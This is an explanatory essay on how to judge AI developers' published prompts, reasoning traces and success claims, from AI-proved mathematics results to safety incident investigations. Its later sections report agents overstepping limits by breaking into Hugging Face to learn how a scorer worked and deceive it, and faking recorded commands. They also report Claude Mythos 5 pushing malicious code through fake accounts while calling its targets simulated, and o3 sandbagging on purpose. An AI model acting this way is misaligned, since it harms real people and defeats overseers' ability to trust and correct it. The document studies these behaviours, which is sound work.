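Huang also describes a published GPT-5.5 Pro transcript in which one prompt gave the model the unit distance proof and told it to use the same approach. Without that prompt, the transcript might look like an independent discovery of the same result, and anyone who saw only the finished argument could easily have credited the model with making the connection.

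The seven successful trials illustrate how little a prompt determines. Five of the proofs build their sets using units, which are algebraic integers whose reciprocals are also algebraic integers. The other two instead take every algebraic integer in a carefully chosen region. In two of the eight trials, the model's first plan went in the wrong direction, and the model recovered in only one. All eight trials used the same prompt, so its text can't explain why different runs found different methods.

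*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tested its own scaffold on the unit distance problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the scaffold had produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. That approach could therefore be found without OpenAI's model or prompt, although the researchers already knew the answer and could have hinted at it when they set up the run.

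### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure the effect. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports an ablation of Ansatz, a scaffold for mathematics. The full system passed all ten tasks, one with a partial solution.

| Version | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 10 |
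| Simple notebook of facts for memory | 8 |
| No graph of explored ideas, and no agent to maintain it | 7 |
| Agents review their own work | 6 |
| No consultation about strategy | 6 |

Every version passed the same five tasks, so all the differences come from the other five. Self-review also accepted a solution that a later audit rejected. A simple count of claimed proofs would not have shown this failure.

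Small ablations can mislead when results depend heavily on luck. Suppose a system solves a task half the time, and researchers include the task because the system once solved it. If they then test an identical copy once, it has a 50% chance of failing, which would look as if something important had been removed. For a fair comparison, researchers also need to run the full system again.

For the cycle double cover prompt, researchers could test the bare problem and the complete text, then remove the assumption that a proof exists, the demand for persistence, the list of approaches, and the adversarial checks one at a time. Another version could use one agent instead of 64. They should also add each part to the bare problem by itself, because two instructions may do the same job, and then removing either one would change nothing even though removing both would ruin the result. They would have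 to keep the total computing budget equal across versions, or they might mistake the benefit of running 64 agents for the benefit of telling them to think independently.

This would take many runs. If one version succeeded in seven of eight attempts and another in four of eight, two equally good prompts would differ by at least that much about 28% of the time. Researchers would need about 58 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 25% one. Each run can use up to 64 agents, so few people outside the AI companies could afford that many runs on a hard problem. Researchers could use easier problems, but an instruction to persist might matter only on hard ones.

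### Published system prompts

A system prompt can affect far more people than the prompt for one proof. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. These prompts contain the date and instructions about tone, formatting and sensitive topics. One from 2025 included an instruction not to begin an answer by praising the question.

An instruction not to flatter people is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted but weaker evidence of how Claude behaved, though readers naturally guess that earlier versions flattered people too much. Deleting the instruction would not necessarily bring the flattery back, because Anthropic also shapes Claude's manner through training, which does not appear in the prompt.

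The system prompts Anthropic publishes have been incomplete. They cover its own apps, while businesses that build on Claude through the programming interface write their own. In 2025 the published prompts left out the descriptions of tools such as web search, which include instructions on when to search and how to use the results. The programmer Simon Willison had to study those in leaked copies. Someone who wanted to know why Claude refused to quote a song lyric from a web page might have found nothing relevant in the published prompt, because the rule was in the search instructions. A user's saved preferences and uploaded files can also enter the context, and the published prompts don't show them.

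### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI started publishing system prompts after its chatbot, Grok, began in May 2025 to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review changes.

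That was a useful reform, but it didn't let outsiders check the explanation. xAI published the prompts it was then using without releasing the altered text or naming the person responsible, so readers had to take its word for both the cause and the lack of authorisation.

The public record was more helpful in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Readers could see that xAI had recently added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted the instruction after the posts appeared. The timing made the instruction an obvious possible cause.

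xAI's own account a few days later was different. It said that an update to code outside the model had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified them through ablations. If so, an extremist post could lead Grok to write an extremist reply, which fits much of what happened. But xAI didn't publish the results of those tests, so nobody outside could tell how much the line on GitHub had contributed, or why Grok's training had left it so easy to push in that direction.

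In a third case that month, a reasoning trace showed behavior that the system prompt did not explain. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first, and the searches were visible in the reasoning that the product displayed. Willison reproduced the behavior and found no instruction to search for Musk's views in the system prompt that Grok gave him. xAI later explained that the model, having no opinion of its own, looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to form independent views.

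## What a published success leaves out

Developers publish a proof, and sometimes its prompt and trace, after a run succeeds, but they seldom publish the failed runs. A reader who sees only the successful run can't tell whether the model nearly always solves such a problem or solved it once in hundreds of tries.

### One success in many runs

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one run. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

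chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof in a single run. The chance that 300 runs all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a developer who runs the model 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting a proof. Another developer, whose model has a 50% chance per run, needs only five runs for a 97% chance. Either developer could then publish a correct proof with a genuine trace, and the two traces might look much the same.

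The success rate matters to anyone who wants to use the model. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs needs 100 runs per proof on average, while one that succeeds in 50% needs two. If a run costs $500, a proof costs $50,000 at the lower rate and $1,000 at the higher one. At the lower rate, somebody also has to pick out the correct proof from about 99 failures.

The same successful trace can reveal a lot or very little about p, depending on how many times the developer ran the model. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that p is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. If the developer ran the model once and it worked, the reader should be about 98% confident that p is 50%, because that result is 50 times as likely at 50% as at 1%. If the developer ran it 300 times and reported only that at least one run worked, the reader should be only about 51% confident, because at least one success was nearly certain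 at either rate.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, so it may overstate the benefit of extra runs. If a model has never learned a theorem that the proof needs, 300 runs may be no better than three. The same arithmetic applies within a run, because a long run can try many ideas. A model that tries 70 ideas, each with an independent 1% chance of working, will succeed in about half its runs. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the computing budget for each run.

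### The success rate on the unit distance problem

After checking the first proof for the unit distance problem, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing power and published a chart of how often they succeeded. Even with the largest token budget, the internal model solved the problem only about half the time, according to Understanding AI.

That is a high success rate for a problem that had been open for 80 years. If the original run had a similar budget and prompt, OpenAI probably didn't need hundreds of attempts, since a model that succeeds half the time has only a 1.6% chance of failing six times in a row. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers writes that he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting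 lucky, though he doesn't say that this happened. A model that succeeds in half its runs doesn't depend on one lucky run, but each run may still involve a lot of trial and error.

Because OpenAI made new runs, the chart isn't biased by the first success. But OpenAI still selected the problem from "a collection of Erdős problems" it had tried the model on, and didn't say how large the collection was or how many others the model had solved. If there were 200 problems, and the model had a 50% chance of solving this one and no chance of solving the rest, the chart would look the same as if the model had a 50% chance of solving each of them.

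Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. Working through lists is a good way to find theorems, but the most famous problem solved this way is a poor guide to how the model will do on the next problem someone gives it.

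### Failures that look like proofs

In the same paper, Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct argument.

A success rate doesn't show how often a model offers a wrong proof instead of admitting failure. Suppose two models each solve a problem in 10 of 100 runs. The first admits failure in the remaining 90, while the second admits failure in 30 and offers a wrong proof in 60. A mathematician can rely on any proof from the first model, but only one in seven from the second is correct. A correct proof and its trace could look the same whichever model produced them.

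A claim of success can also be wrong when the mathematics is right, in which case checking the proofs won't expose the mistake. According to Smithsonian magazine, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution.

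### Ten results and a rumour

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results by an internal version of Astra. It put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), who took this as the price of each solution, noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. He also wanted to see the prompts. OpenAI kept the reasoning traces private and instead provided a document in which the model used them to reconstruct how each proof came together.

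A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour from a mathematician's blog that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. OpenAI announced an average cost of $200 per solved problem. If the rumour is right and each failure cost as much as a success, the total was about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. That might still be a bargain for a major theorem, but it is 50 times the announced average.

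### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. This time the company also said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9.3% of those it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those tried. The model solved special cases of another 27%. The 722 manuscripts are a poor measure of success because there are nearly two for each of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues also recall a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. That rate may well come from a different set of problems, and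 a developer can raise its rate by choosing easier ones.

An average success rate of 9.3% doesn't show how reliable the model is on any one problem. The model might have a 9.3% chance on every problem, in which case a second pass through the unsolved ones would solve about 337 more. Or it might solve the same 372 every time and never solve the rest. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and OpenAI could find out by running a random sample of the problems again.

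*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People therefore probably didn't steer the model towards those proofs through a long conversation, but the developer could have given the same prompt to fresh agents many times.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is a minimum because few people can have read much of the collection by then.

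Errors can also spread between papers. One manuscript in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The manuscript relies on two other new results from the same release, so a serious mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof.

### Prompts, reasoning and costs

OpenAI's disclosures changed considerably over five months:

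| Release | Prompts | Reasoning | Problems tried | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, unit distance problem | None | A rewritten trace | A collection of unstated size | A chart of success against computing budget |
| Summer, ten results | None | Reconstructions written by the model | Not stated | About $2,000 for the ten solutions |
| October, 372 problems | For ten results | Summaries for the same ten | About 4,000 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result |

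Only ten of the 372 results, less than 3%, come with prompts and summaries. Ten picked at random could still reveal a lot. If 30% of all the traces contained some habit, such as guessing the key step and justifying it later, a random ten would have a 97% chance of including at least one example. But OpenAI chose these ten, perhaps for their interest or clarity, so readers can't rely on that figure. If OpenAI had also published ten failed runs, readers could have seen whether the successful runs did anything differently.

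The three-hour figure comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues very roughly convert it to between $100 and $1,000. It is an average per result, which seems to leave out the 3,600 or so problems on which the model made no progress. If those also took three hours each, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. Failed runs could easily take longer than successful ones, because the model can stop once it finds a proof.

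The average may not include the most impressive work either. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more computing power. For comparison, TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

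A large release can also help answer questions that a single trace can't. The unit distance trace led Arul Shankar to wonder whether the model was predisposed to attempt constructions. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples. This is evidence against a strong tendency to look for counterexamples, but the October model was newer, and the share also depends on how many of the 4,000 conjectures were false.

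Axios' *AI is changing math* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and Google had also made advances. Google had said in May that its system had solved nine open Erdős problems, two of them more than 50 years old, according to Understanding AI. Nine solutions show that the system can sometimes solve such problems, but readers need the number of attempts to judge how often. An earlier study of Google's AlphaEvolve was more useful because it included the number of problems tried. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tested that system on 67 optimisation problems and reported that it improved on the literature in some cases. Readers of the October release know roughly how many problems OpenAI tried, and they should ask Anthropic and Google for the same number whenever either announces a theorem.

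### What no single trace or prompt contains

Even a complete prompt and raw trace from one run would leave out much of what produced the result.

- **Training data.** OpenAI said that it hadn't trained the unit distance model specifically for mathematics or targeted it at that problem. This is helpful, but a general-purpose model can still have practised on many similar problems. If it had seen a hundred exercises in which a tower of number fields gave a surprising construction, its success would be less evidence of originality than if it had seen none. The trace would look much the same.
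- **Computing power.** The length of a raw trace gives a rough idea of how much work one agent did, but other agents may have worked in parallel, with traces that stayed private.
- **The model version.** According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model behind the October results on 28 August, and by 21 September it had already resolved more than 100 open problems. The manuscripts' file names carry dates from 18 September to early October. If training continued during those weeks, the papers came from successive versions, and the later ones may have been able to solve problems that the earlier ones couldn't.
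- **Human choices.** People chose the problems, decided which outputs deserved checking, and often edited the text. Staff prepared the manuscripts for the ten summer results with the model's help. If a mathematician looks through 20 outputs and recognises the one promising argument, that judgement is part of how the result came about, but it happens after the trace has ended.

A developer would need only half a page to state the model version, the number of runs, the total computing power and how it selected the output. The training data is harder to disclose, since the developer may not want to publish it and may not know which parts mattered. It could at least search the data for the problem and for similar proofs, and report what it found.

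### The Leiden Declaration and OpenAI's reply

Mathematicians had asked for more openness before the October release. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden, according to the London Mathematical Society. Gizmodo reported that the declaration had 16 authors and more than 130 signatories at publication, and that its recommendations cover individual researchers, organisations, governments and companies.

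According to The Next Web's summary, the Declaration says mathematicians should disclose every AI tool they use in a paper, take personal responsibility for its correctness, and refuse to list an AI system as an author. It also warns that researchers may start to favour questions because a machine can work on them rather than because experts think they matter, which would be selection on a larger scale. If companies mostly try problems with short statements and checkable answers, their successes will make AI look better at mathematics in general than it is, because mathematics also involves building theories and deciding what to ask.

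Rodrigo Ochigame, who co-wrote the Declaration, applied its demand for openness to the unit distance announcement. He complained in the New York Times that companies keep secret the "basic information needed to assess the scientific meaning of the result", Smithsonian magazine reports. His claim that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods or computing resources is slightly overstated, because the announcement included the success chart and described the model as general-purpose. But he was right about the prompts and the training data, and the chart didn't show how much computing the original discovery took. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Jim Portegies blames commercial interest for the secrecy around AI proofs.

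A second group of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), dealt with OpenAI directly. It has nine members, including Gowers and Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, which takes no payment. On 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its survey, AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Its recommendations start from the norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

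OpenAI followed some of this advice. It says it published the ten summaries, the computing estimate and the number of problems attempted to be transparent, and that it drew on the group's recommendations in deciding how to release the results. But it refused to stop testing internal models, arguing that these tests help it develop better tools for scientists. It also said it was working on releasing the model responsibly.

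That is a fair reason to test a model before release, but it doesn't justify withholding the failures. OpenAI could keep testing and publish every attempt in a table. Giving mathematicians access to the model would be better still, because they could choose their own open problems and measure the success rate.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Leech and colleagues report that about 42% of the October results came with a complete, computer-checked proof in Lean. Selective publication doesn't make those proofs any less valid.

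Proofs are unusual because a valid proof is just as valid if it came after a million failures. By contrast, if a company tests 4,000 useless drugs and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about 200 of the drugs will appear to work, and publishing only those would mislead doctors. Trying 4,000 conjectures doesn't produce false theorems in this way, because Lean rejects any argument with an invalid step, however many arguments the model submits.

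People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. This is fairly easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main mathematical library.

The Lean file would be the same whether the model found the proof in its first run or its 300th. It doesn't include the price, the model version or the training data. Lean would also accept a proof copied from an old paper, so the ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature could all have passed.

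Automatic checking, however, makes a low success rate less of a problem. If a model succeeds once in 100 runs and writes every attempt in Lean, a computer can discard the 99 failures, and the user pays only for computing time. If the model writes ordinary prose, a mathematician may have to read many plausible but wrong proofs to find the right one. More than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, so people still had to do that reading.

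## Quoted reasoning in safety reports and incident investigations

When a model misbehaves, investigators usually want to know why. A program can check a proof without a record of how the model found it, but it cannot check an explanation of misbehavior. Developers and evaluators therefore quote the model's raw trace, often a sentence or two from a text millions of tokens long.

### What one quotation can establish

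In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. One of them wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. METR quotes the line in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The quoted reasoning is good evidence that the agent had noticed the limits of its task, since the agent is unlikely to have described them correctly by accident. It is weaker evidence of why the agent continued. The agent mentioned an impossible task and the example of its peers, but tests with planted cues have shown that a trace can omit what influenced the model's behavior.

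One quotation can also disprove a claim about every agent. METR found an agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part. But that agent's reasoning alone would mislead readers about how most agents behaved, because over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the group's message board joined the attack.

Quoting a trace doesn't show how often similar traces occur, and a large enough collection will contain a quotation to support almost any claim. If one trace in 1,000 contains a sinister remark, a developer with a million traces has about 1,000 such remarks to choose from. A safety report that quotes three of them would look the same if half of all traces contained one.

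### The motive for the Hugging Face attack

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The difference matters for preventing another break-in. Better protection for answer keys might stop an agent trying to steal solutions, but one trying to fool the scorer may attack anything that could reveal how the scorer works.

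Many of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, all containing raw traces. They couldn't read them all, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both tags.

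METR's conclusion depends on which motive was primary. Sol judged that the scorer was the primary motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. If 15 of the agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the two motives would be tied. METR acknowledges that the motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

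The agents' actions support METR's view better than the tags do, because that evidence doesn't depend on whether the agents described their motives faithfully. Many were already confident that their task had no solution, so stealing one would have been pointless. Before the attack, most of the messages on their board were about ways to trick the scorer, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about it.

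At least 96 transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer, so even the record of actions had to be read with some care. METR found only small, obvious fakes and no sign that agents had also tried to doctor their reasoning.

The most useful experiment would have been to tell new agents that nobody would read their transcripts. If the original agents were attacking to learn about the scorer, fewer of the new ones should have attacked. METR couldn't run this experiment because about 95% of the original agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

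Using Sol as the reader created another problem, because Sol was also the other model involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's write-up didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. A second copy of Sol reviewed the case, and its review suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents had approved the submission.

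Counts also depended on Sol's search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%. A percentage from an AI reader is more informative than a single quotation, but it needs the same scrutiny as the scores from hint tests, which varied a lot depending on the judge.

### Whether Mythos 5 thought its targets were real

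That July, during a cybersecurity test with internet access at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this as sustained action against real people and organisations. In August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

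If a model's reasoning trace describes the maintainer as part of a simulation, one explanation is that the model misunderstood its situation and would have behaved well if it had known the maintainer was real. Another is that the model was making an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Rereading the trace can't show which explanation is right, but they predict different behaviour when the situation changes.

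AISI therefore rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again under different conditions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although it should have if that belief had been driving them.

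The model may not have believed what it was told, and everything in the replay was in fact simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The question itself may have made the model consider harm it had ignored during the task. But that would hardly excuse the attacks, since the model was able to recognise the harm and didn't stop to do so.

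So the quoted belief is a weak reason to dismiss the incident as a misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers and warn that invalid justifications could also make monitoring harder.

Anthropic's separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Anthropic examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and went through the other eight. Nine transcripts are few enough for people to read themselves, which METR couldn't do with 1,300.

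Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Comparing only the runs in which the model never mentions a test wouldn't settle the disagreement, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

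### Words with no agreed meaning

Readers sometimes disagree about what a quotation means. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper quotes raw traces of OpenAI's o3 from tests of whether models secretly break rules or deliberately underperform. Some excerpts are easy to follow. In one test, o3 read that a model that scored too well in chemistry wouldn't be deployed, and reasoned that it should get questions wrong on purpose.

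Other excerpts use ordinary English words, such as "watchers", "vantage", "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", where no person would write them, sometimes several in a row. "Watchers" might mean people monitoring the model, which would be alarming in a trace about breaking rules. It might also mean the program that grades the answer, or it might be a verbal habit with no fixed meaning. "Illusions" might refer to deception, or to nothing in particular.

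Comparing how often a model uses a word in different settings would help show whether the word is linked to misconduct. If "watchers" appears in 30% of the traces in which o3 breaks a rule and in 30% of those in which it does routine arithmetic, the word isn't a sign of misconduct. If it appears in only 1% of the arithmetic traces, it deserves attention, even if nobody can define it. Readers can't make this comparison from isolated excerpts, and people naturally pick the strangest ones to publish.

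Researchers can also test whether models use the illegible parts of their traces. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), accuracy fell by 53% when models had to answer using only the readable parts. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less readable traces were no more likely to reach the right answer. The illegible passages apparently contain something the model uses in that attempt, though writing illegibly doesn't seem to give it an advantage.

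In a separate experiment, the OpenAI and Apollo researchers found causal evidence that o3's awareness of being tested reduced its covert behaviour, and that unawareness increased it. This supports taking remarks about tests seriously, but it doesn't establish what "watchers" means.

METR's investigators had similar trouble understanding the Hugging Face agents. They first took the word "PHASEONE" for a phase of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In another trace, an agent considered keeping a method to itself to avoid a "service patch". The phrase may have meant a software fix or, more broadly, people noticing and responding. METR left one passage out of its report because it was too unsure of the meaning even to paraphrase it.

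Paraphrasing can hide this problem from readers. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw passages, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others in normal English, put them in curly brackets, and marked the parts it was unsure about. Without the brackets and marks, a reader might think the agents wrote much more clearly than they did. The report opens with a diagram that uses quotations from three agents to show a typical path into the attack. METR discloses this, but someone who saw only the diagram could take it for one agent's reasoning.

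### The developer's selection and the outsider's reading

| | Hugging Face | Mythos 5 | o3 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the quotations | METR and Redwood Research, within OpenAI's limits | AISI and Anthropic, separately | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
| Who had the full transcripts | OpenAI, and the investigators while on its premises | AISI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
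| How much they covered | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly read by AI | Nine runs with unsanctioned actions, plus AISI's replays | Tests in more than 180 environments |
| Main check besides reading | Sorting by AI, and comparison with messages and actions | Replays under changed conditions | An experiment on awareness of being tested |

A developer has the most material, because it knows how it trained the model and can search every trace, including those from before an incident. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR couldn't have found this, because training was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

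But the developer also has an interest in how the account makes it look. It can quote an agent that hesitated or one that didn't, and readers can't see what it left out. Developers do publish unflattering material, as OpenAI did about its training, but they can still omit other damaging facts.

How much outside investigators can find depends on the data they get. METR's team began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. When OpenAI traced messages about the attack back to the agents that wrote them, it found only about a quarter in that set. The investigators asked for more and eventually received transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded commands, which an honest report written after the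 first visit would have missed.

Confidential access came with other limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at certain dates and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating the text.

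That candour is reassuring, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return still has a reason to be tactful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports isn't fully independent confirmation. AISI was in a stronger position with Mythos 5 because it had run the test itself and could replay it without asking Anthropic for the transcripts.

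Preparing data for outsiders can expose a developer's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models getting into real systems without permission. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set in which the model had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

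Readers can learn far more about how rare such incidents are from those numbers than from four quotations. The numbers still depend on the filter and on Claude, and Anthropic's first search had shown how an automated search can fail. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, with wide access to transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information. Eight weeks is much better than six days, but METR will still have to leave most of the reading to AI to cover more than a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

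### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI also publishes misalignment reports, which describe unwanted behaviour it has found in its models and can quote the reasoning behind it. Because these reports are ongoing, readers don't have to wait for a break-in that makes the news. They can also compare reports over time to see whether a behaviour or a strange phrase recurs in a later model.

OpenAI still decides which behaviour gets a report and which passages to quote. A rise in the number of reports could mean that its models are behaving worse, or that OpenAI has become better at detecting misbehaviour or more willing to report it. To tell which, readers would need to know how many traces OpenAI searched, how it searched them, and how many contained the behaviour.

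Repeated tests under the same conditions can supply the rates that quotations lack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares three OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests and finds that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A misalignment report could pair each quotation with a comparison like this, so that readers see both what the behaviour looks like and whether it is becoming more common.
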